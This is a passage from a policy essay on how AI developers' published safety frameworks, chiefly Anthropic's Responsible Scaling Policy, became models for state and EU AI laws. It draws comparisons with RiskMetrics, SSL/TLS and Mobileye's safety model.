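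Anthropic raised a record 81.3 billion dollars when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but the total doesn't show how much of that, if any, was a reward for safety. Investors were also buying a company with 16.8 billion dollars of revenue in the previous quarter, according to press reports cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* considered safety central to Anthropic's brand and therefore expected the company to tell investors more about safety than its rivals do.

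A reputation for caution can also put some customers off. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also listed "political backlash" over its views on AI safety as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Lawyers draft such warnings to cover possibilities, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic lost any sales. But the refusal fits Spence's pattern better than any document does, because the company lost a large customer over it.

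A better test would be easy enough to design. Researchers could show purchasing managers the same AI product with and without a published safety framework, vary whether an outsider had checked it, and ask what they would pay. They could also compare a company's sales before and after it published a framework with those of a similar company that didn't publish one.

### The November 2026 statement

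On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center's evidence included the February revision of the policy, Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

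Anthropic's published policies did not protect it from this charge and provided some of the evidence for it. The signatories think the company removed the expensive part of its policy and kept the reputation. That is a fair objection to dropping the commitment to pause, which could have cost more than anything else in the document, but it doesn't follow that the rest costs nothing.

The list is weak evidence about how much the public or customers trust Anthropic. The signatories selected themselves, and they disagree about what a safe company would do. Leaders of PauseAI, who want AI development to stop, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival developer xAI, which received an F in the July index. Still, the list includes computer scientists and safety researchers who are qualified to judge a safety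 policy, and Anthropic's evidently did not reassure them.

The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company and benefits from doing so. In November, critics therefore targeted the company that reviewers had ranked highest in July. Both judgements can be right, since the highest grade was only a C+. But other developers could conclude that it is safer to promise little, even though exposure to this kind of criticism is what makes a promise credible.

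Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered many of the same criticisms in an October public reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints and summarises the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei argued that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that developers can build AI responsibly, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He thinks it works far better when the company pursuing it is among the leading developers. He also listed things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, support for a California law on AI safety, and the refusal that led to the dispute with the Pentagon. Constantin (2026) adds in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

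Anthropic itself makes this signalling argument, which relies on actions that a careless company would be unlikely to copy. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. A costly act is evidence of carefulness only if a careless company would have acted differently. For example, a developer short of computing power might delay a launch anyway and describe the delay as caution.

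Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, but he defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a rigid rule could force a company to stop work over a badly designed test. But a careless company would ask for flexibility too, and the original promise was valuable to buyers because it would hold even when it became hard to keep. Nate Soares, one of the signatories, sets a higher standard. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he argues that a company that builds dangerous technology because it can do so more safely than others must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that make this seem necessary.

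On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the prospectus, which investors rely on and for which the company is legally liable. He concludes that Anthropic will invite outside evaluators in on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

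The stock market could also make the promise more expensive to keep. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, which gives investors a reason to press the company. In the worked example, if that pressure raised the cost of each delay from 2 to 4, the careful company would pay 12 for a reputation worth 10 and would have a commercial reason to abandon its policy. A long delay by Anthropic now would therefore be better evidence of its carefulness than the four months it held Mythos back as a private company.

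## How did companies' own safety policies become a model for law?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has shaped legislation, though it did not protect the company from its critics. The policy came out in September 2023. By July 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish a document of the same kind, and the European Union had set out a similar duty. The policy had gone through all four stages, from published to required. Legislators adopted its form but left out its most demanding promise, which Anthropic withdrew in February 2026.

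### The idea in 2023

The policy made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would put a matching set of safeguards in place. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required stronger protections than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

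Anthropic's 2023 policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research centre GovAI. Suppose a new model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, and the filters meant to block such requests still let many through. Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until the filters worked, even if a competitor released something similar first.

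OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Williams and Freund credit Anthropic with being the first company to publish one. METR also suggested wording for an escape clause, which would let a company set its commitments aside if a less careful rival came close to building a more capable model. METR had no cloud service or model to sell, so commercial motives can't fully explain where the format came from.

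Anthropic's hopes for its safety policy may help explain why it adopted the policy so publicly. In a post introducing the third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped to encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, which might become "voluntary industry standards" or inform AI laws. Anthropic wrote this account after the laws had passed, when it was tempting to present them as part of a plan. But the hope of influencing law was there from the start. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3, argued that broad agreement on such policies would make well-enforced regulation easier to get.

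### Twelve companies and a summit

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, so the format is well into the *used* stage.

Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, and the timing is consistent with that. But it is unclear how many of the 11 would have written something anyway, because METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry and governments were starting to ask developers about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's acknowledgement names METR and "industry best practices" but not Anthropic, though OpenAI may have been reluctant to credit its closest competitor. Anthropic probably made the format respectable sooner by showing that a leading developer could publish such commitments and still compete.

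Governments then began to expect these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, which is similar to Anthropic's promise to pause. Nobody could enforce these commitments, but a signatory that published nothing would have broken a promise to two governments, and it could no longer dismiss the frameworks as one competitor's unusual practice.

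### The European Code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which by default means models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

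The Code adopted the idea of a written framework that sets out how a developer finds, measures and limits severe risks. Signatories also have to report to the EU's AI Office on each covered model and on serious incidents. Each developer still defines its own risk tiers, rather than using Anthropic's safety levels, and decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must state and justify that decision. OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of the document that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels.

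The Code also names the risks that every signatory must consider. One is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a campaign that distorts an election. OpenAI's framework includes manipulation but describes the company's approach as "exploratory", and OpenAI thinks it can handle the problem better by monitoring a released model than by testing it beforehand. Here the regulators gave the company a subject to work on, whereas the format itself came from companies.

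### What California took over

California's legislature had tried a stricter approach first. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire outside auditors and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations. The bill that followed, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

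California's SB 53 turned a de facto standard into a legal one. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature added that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, and that reporting therefore had to become mandatory.

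SB 53 applies in full to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than 500 million dollars of annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have begun to. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
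- the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them
- the use of outsiders to assess risks
- the security of unreleased model weights
- risks from models that the company uses only internally.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Most of this list resembles the Responsible Scaling Policy, but legislators took other parts of the law from elsewhere. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This followed the experts' recommendation of an adverse event system, which combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. The law also protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic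 risk. Developers must also publish a short report with each new model, which can be a model card or system card.

SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of safety. It sets no thresholds of its own and never requires a developer to pause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer has to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks. The committee had also analysed an earlier version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million.

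### Can a developer promise nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be badly inadequate as a national law. Its main objection is that the law holds a company only to its own promises and lets it promise very little. A developer could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A developer that had promised more could drop the commitment by publishing an update. Even a company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty to reduce it.

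The group also points out that nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks, so the Attorney General would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or his own suspicions to learn of a breach. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

Supporters have two replies, the first of which is that the law guards against backsliding. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill before it passed, argued that without a law developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that commitments could no longer "be abandoned quietly".

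The other reply is that legislators don't know enough to set a minimum. Anthropic thought "prescriptive technical mandates" had spoiled SB 1047, and its own experience partly supports this. After two years of testing models against thresholds it had written itself, the company could not always tell whether a model had crossed one. A legislature that fixed such a test in law would probably have done worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that Congress could give an agency the power to develop and update standards based on companies' best existing practices, instead of writing the tests itself.

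The objection about minimum quality is stronger than the replies, partly because a law that enforces a company's own promises also rewards vague ones. One developer might promise that two outside laboratories will test every new model for biological risks before release, while another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If both then release a model that no outsider has tested, only the first has broken the law.

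A penalty of 1 million dollars is also small for these companies. Anthropic's reported revenue for the quarter before its share sale works out to that much about every eight minutes. Being caught therefore hurts a company mostly through bad publicity, which it already risked when it broke a voluntary promise. The law mainly makes being caught more likely, because it protects employees who speak up and makes false statements an offence.

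Anthropic asked for the rules that follow SB 53 to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill as passed required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It would have let the state act against a developer with a bad framework, as well as one that ignored its framework.

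Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it substantially. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described the changes as clarifications, including a duty to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria". But the 2026 amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A developer faces at most $1 million for its first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for each later one,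 down from $30 million. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

New York kept two differences from California's law that could matter. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. The office could in principle demand more detailed frameworks than California does. California's legislators had refused their Attorney General even the narrower power to adjust which developers the law covers.

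Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also copies California's wording, opening its definition of catastrophic risk with the same phrases, including the figure of 50 people.

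Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without established standards.

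That complaint overstates how much judgement the audit requires. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The Center thinks this is worth having but warns that several developers' frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can test. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, made the related point in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a developer could follow its framework, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

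| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

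State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer could hardly write a separate framework for each state, so the template works as a national standard for the few companies it covers. The fates of SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act might suggest that it also took the place of stricter laws.

### Version 3

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had helped inspire the law. The company no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. It separated the safeguards it would maintain whatever competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons as a commitment, but security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, which the old policy had required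 at a later level, became an industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. Delaying dangerous models would reduce the risk if every leading developer did it, and none would fall behind the others. If Anthropic alone delayed, the others would release similar models anyway, so the public would be little safer and Anthropic would lose the customers and influence that support its safety research. Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

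In a review of its own record, the company credited the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous content and with influencing other developers and the new laws. It also said it had been able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

Anthropic was less satisfied with the thresholds, which it had hoped would persuade governments to act. Its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic helped fund a long laboratory trial to resolve the question. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments were unlikely to take drastic action over a threshold when the company itself couldn't say whether a model had crossed it.

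Another argument for the change, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger an expensive delay. In place of the pause, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress.

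Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some had heard from Anthropic's staff that the policy required it to pause, and said that people had made career decisions on that basis. But the 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment had always been conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. The condition is a poor defence, because it appeared only in a footnote and Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading.

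Other critics accept the collective action problem and ask why Anthropic isn't doing more to solve it. Only governments can make every developer slow down together, so by its own reasoning the company should be campaigning hard for stronger rules. Karnofsky thinks sufficient regulation looks unlikely. Critics object that the political mood depends partly on what the leading developers tell the public, so Anthropic can't treat it as fixed.

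Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. In their view, a company that couldn't meet its old commitments alone could pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and argue that the added risk was small, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last. They still worry that developers who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken them without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

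This worry matters more now that the frameworks have legal force, because a law that holds companies to their own frameworks weakens when the frameworks do. The revision also exposed a gap in the supporters' case for SB 53. Before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. SB 53 requires a company to follow, and justify changes to, only the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the scaling policy without triggering those duties, as long as the compliance framework stayed the same. It gave its reasons publicly anyway, though SB 53 doesn't seem to have required it to.

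### Influence as a motive

OpenAI has divided its documents in the same way. Its Frontier Governance Framework, announced in May 2026, covers specific legal duties in California and Europe. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework's stated purpose is compliance, so it is better evidence that laws now shape company frameworks than that OpenAI wanted to shape the laws.

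OpenAI has stated that second aim elsewhere. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that aligned state frameworks could "create a de facto national direction of travel". In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) urged the federal government to build on the three state laws. The blueprint appeared in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require the largest developers to publish frameworks and system cards.

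So both companies want laws built on documents they already produce. Their reasons are less certain. One plausible reason is that a company that has published a framework for years can comply by editing it, while a competitor without one has to start from nothing. This is Harhoff and colleagues' argument about fit, applied to a statute instead of a new machine. Another possible reason is that a mandate keeps less careful competitors from undercutting a careful company, which is how Anthropic explains its support. Either motive would produce the same lobbying for SB 53, so we can't infer the motive from the endorsement.

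Some evidence counts against the more cynical reading. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below 500 million dollars from its main duties, so large companies could not easily use it against start-ups. Anthropic also asked for stricter rules than the state adopted, and both companies supported the Illinois bill despite its audits, which other parts of the industry fought. But the audits test each company against its own stated policies, so neither has much to fear from them.

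Publishing a framework could also give a company legal protection. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's text doesn't show who asked for this protection. If the bill became law, developers could limit their liability at little cost by publishing a framework.

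OpenAI has also begun to describe how outsiders should check its work. Its guidance for assessors, published on 22 September 2026, names four areas for review and seven principles, according to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026). One area is the *safety case*, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, with its assumptions and uncertainties stated. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its staff kept to the conditions. Another area is a model's safeguards, which assessors would try to break. Developers would get time to fix problems before the assessors published their findings, and could request redactions.

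OpenAI's stated aim is to let assessors challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Much of the guidance is sensible, and security researchers also normally give a company time to fix a flaw they find. Any effect on law has to be inferred, but the timing makes it worth considering. A week earlier, Altman had argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, and OpenAI has now supplied a definition of a safety case. Illinois, meanwhile, requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier models. Auditors preparing for 2028 will look for a method to follow, and the most detailed one available may come from a company due for an audit.

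Smaller organisations make similar offers more openly. On 1 October 2026 EC-Council (2026), which sells cybersecurity training and certificates, released the second version of its Adopt, Defend, Govern framework. It offered the framework free to every government, regulator and standards body, along with crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one set of rules to those of another. Offering it to regulators leaves little doubt that EC-Council wants official use. Its business suggests a commercial motive too. If a regulator adopted the framework, people would need training in it, and EC-Council would be well placed to sell that training.

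## When have free methods become standards in other industries?

EC-Council hopes its free framework will become a standard, as J.P. Morgan's method for measuring how much it could lose in financial markets largely did in the 1990s. The American bank gave the method away in 1994, and by 1998 large banks were using the same kind of measure to calculate how much capital regulators required them to hold. Netscape, Mobileye and Microsoft also gave away methods or formats that ended up with standards bodies. Netscape's encryption protocol now protects most web traffic, while Mobileye's safety model for self-driving cars led to a standard that leaves out the numbers.

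### RiskMetrics and value at risk

In the 1980s, each trading desk at a bank tended to measure risk in its own units, such as sensitivity to oil prices or to the yen, which could not be added together. J.P. Morgan built a system that combined these measures into one figure, value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should stay below on, for example, 95 days out of 100. According to *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002), the bank's managers received the figure at a meeting at 4.15 every afternoon, and the chairman got a copy.

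In its simplest form, VaR = z × σ × V. V is the value of the portfolio and σ is the standard deviation of its daily return, a measure of how much it typically moves in a day. z depends on the confidence level the bank chooses, and is 1.65 for 95% if returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A portfolio worth 100 million dollars with a σ of 1% therefore has a VaR of 1.65 million dollars. The bank should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, but the formula doesn't estimate how much more.

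σ is hard to estimate because it depends on how the holdings move together. Suppose the portfolio has two holdings of 50 million dollars, each with a σ of 1%. If they always rise and fall together, the VaR is still 1.65 million. If their movements are unrelated, gains on one often offset losses on the other, and the VaR falls to 1.17 million. A bank needs to know the σ of hundreds of prices and how they move together, and J.P. Morgan published this data free every day, along with its method.

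J.P. Morgan had shown its system to clients at a research conference in 1993, and some asked to buy or lease it. The bank didn't sell software, so Till Guldimann, who ran its research for clients, suggested publishing the method and the data and letting software companies build the programs. The bank launched RiskMetrics in October 1994 with a public relations firm and a tour of several cities. Euromoney's *Credit Risk* reported that the release won praise for altruism and was also a superb way of marketing the Morgan name. When the bank later gave away a similar method for loans, it hoped regulators would come to accept that one too.

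Holton considers RiskMetrics a feat of publicity and "not a technical breakthrough", since most of it described what banks already did. The timing helped, because several companies announced huge trading losses in 1994, and the British bank Barings collapsed a few months later. Software companies had advance notice of the release and started promoting compatible programs. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), by the company that took over the method, calls RiskMetrics the benchmark for measuring financial risk. Reuters (1998) reported that more than 10,000 risk managers were using RiskMetrics and its sister products by October 1998.

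J.P. Morgan was only partly responsible for the spread of VaR. In a 1993 survey of 80 firms that dealt in derivatives, 30% already used it to support trading limits. That year the Group of 30, a body of senior financiers and officials, recommended it in a report, though J.P. Morgan's chairman led the study.

Regulators then gave banks a much stronger reason to use VaR. In 1993 the Basel Committee, whose members supervise banks in the major economies, had proposed that every bank calculate its market risk with one rather crude formula. Banks objected that their own models were better, and in January 1996 the Committee agreed to let them use those models if their supervisors approved. Under the conditions in the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to calculate VaR every day at 99% confidence for a ten-day period, using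 at least a year of data. It had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times its average VaR over the last 60 days.

For the 100 million dollar portfolio, 99% confidence raises z to 2.33. Banks could convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives about 7.4 million dollars. If that figure held steady for 60 days, the bank would need three times as much capital, or about 22 million dollars. The Committee tripled the figure because it knew that models had weaknesses, such as that extreme price movements are more common than the normal distribution implies and that past prices can be a poor guide to future ones. Even so, that December the Basel Committee (1996) reported that banks' own models would generally require less capital than the standard formula, and it wanted that difference to encourage banks to develop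 good models.

The Committee accepted VaR, the type of measure J.P. Morgan had made famous, but it didn't adopt RiskMetrics. The free data gave each day 6% less weight than the day after it, so the average observation was only about 17 trading days old. The Basel rules required an effective period of at least a year, so a bank that had learned VaR from RiskMetrics could still have to calculate it differently for its supervisor.

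J.P. Morgan gave up control of RiskMetrics in stages. It first let Reuters, the news and data company, run the service and develop a better version to sell, while the basic version stayed free (WatersTechnology, *JP Morgan To Let Reuters Manage, Sell New Versions Of Riskmetrics VAR*). In 1998 J.P. Morgan and Reuters became the main shareholders of a new company, the RiskMetrics Group, which also combined free and paid products, much like Promptfoo's open-core model. In 2010 MSCI, which sells stock indices and risk models, agreed to buy the company for about $1.55 billion (MSCI, 2010). But none of these owners could decide which models a bank could use to calculate its required capital, because that was up to the bank's supervisor.

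### What VaR did for safety

VaR gave managers a total risk figure they had previously lacked, and J.P. Morgan used it to replace a cumbersome system of trading limits. But users of the same method didn't always get the same answer. Holton describes a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel gave identical portfolios and data to 11 software companies that had all implemented RiskMetrics. The standard deviation of the results was 1% of the median for simple currency contracts but 21% for interest rate swaps. Holton thinks ordinary software checks could solve this.

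The financial crisis of 2007–09 exposed problems with VaR that better software would not have fixed. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that VaR ignored any loss with a probability below 1%, which gave banks a perverse incentive to take that kind of risk. For example, if a trade earns a little on 99.5% of days and loses 50 million dollars on the rest, its 99% VaR shows no loss. The models had also relied on diversification that disappeared in the crisis, as if the two unrelated holdings in the earlier example had started to move together.

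Banks couldn't sell their positions within ten days either, because so many of them held similar ones. In the 1990s, Bob Litzenberger of Goldman Sachs had warned that if many firms managed their risk by VaR, they might all cut their positions at the same time and drive prices against one another. Holton expected purchases by other firms to offset most of the sales. The crisis was closer to what Litzenberger feared, although the Committee blamed the similar holdings, not the shared measure.

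JPMorgan Chase, the successor to J.P. Morgan, later misused a VaR model of its own. In January 2012 its investment office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row, then switched to a new model that appeared to halve its VaR, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank soon found that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and returned to the old one. The office's trades eventually lost 6.2 billion dollars. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Senate investigators concluded that executives had missed numerous red flags and that the bank had tried to hide losses.

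The Basel Committee (2013) then tested how consistent banks' models were by asking banks to model the same hypothetical portfolios. The results varied significantly, and generally more for complex positions. In 2016 the Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The trade with the hidden 50 million dollar loss has an expected shortfall of about 10 million dollars, because the loss occurs in a fifth of those outcomes.

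Many banks still don't have to use the new measure. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a delay until the end of 2029, subject to a veto, to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage to American and British ones (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). Risk managers expect only a few trading desks to use banks' own models even after further reforms (Wilkes, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, 2026). So regulators may end up closer to the common formula they proposed in 1993, though a much better version of it.

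### SSL and TLS

In the mid-1990s Netscape made the leading web browser and sold software for running websites. Its business depended on people shopping online, but they had reason to hesitate because card numbers sent over the internet passed through strangers' computers. Netscape's engineers wrote a protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to protect those numbers. The website sends the browser a certificate in which an outside organisation vouches for the site's identity. The browser and the site then agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other.

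Netscape published the SSL specification in 1995 and let others implement it. Both ends of an encrypted connection must use the same protocol, so adoption by websites encouraged adoption by browser makers, and vice versa. Microsoft designed a competing protocol but also had to support SSL in its browser, because its users wanted to visit online shops that used it.

The competition ended at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body where engineers agree on internet protocols, which published Transport Layer Security (TLS) in January 1999. The specification describes the changes from the last version of SSL as "not dramatic". Tim Dierks, who co-wrote it, later recalled that the new name and some of the changes were part of a bargain between the companies, because the IETF didn't want to look as if it was just approving Netscape's work. Netscape held a patent on SSL but encouraged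 people to use the protocol royalty-free, on certain conditions. AOL bought Netscape a few months after TLS was published, and the browser eventually disappeared, but TLS did not depend on either company.

Public access also helped outsiders find mistakes. In September 1995 two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed that Netscape's browser generated its secret keys from guessable information such as the time of day. Netscape quickly fixed this and redesigned the protocol the next year. In 2014 Google researchers published an attack on the redesigned version, and the IETF told everyone to stop using that version. One successful attack proves that a protocol is weak, so arguments about security are easier to settle than arguments about market risk.

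TLS has made it much harder to steal data in transit, one of the clearest safety benefits a free method has produced. But it doesn't ensure that a website is legitimate. A criminal can get a certificate for a fake bank's website, and TLS will then encrypt customers' passwords on their way to the criminal.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model in August 2017, the month Intel completed its purchase of the company. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, who wrote it, argued that nobody could prove a self-driving car safe by test driving alone, because it would take about 30 billion miles. They proposed rules defining a safe distance and a proper response to danger, so that a car following them would never cause a crash, though careless drivers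 could still hit it. Mobileye also had a commercial reason to want a shared definition, since a carmaker that could show its car had followed agreed rules would have a better defence after an accident.

The main rule covers the distance to the car in front. The model assumes the worst plausible case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind speeds up until it responds, and then brakes only gently. The minimum distance is:

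d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. During that time the car behind accelerates at a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. B is the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, no gap is necessary.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. If b is 4, the car behind must stay about 30 metres back. If b is 6, about 17 metres is enough. These values are illustrative, but a company that picked the higher b could let its cars drive much closer and still claim to follow the model.

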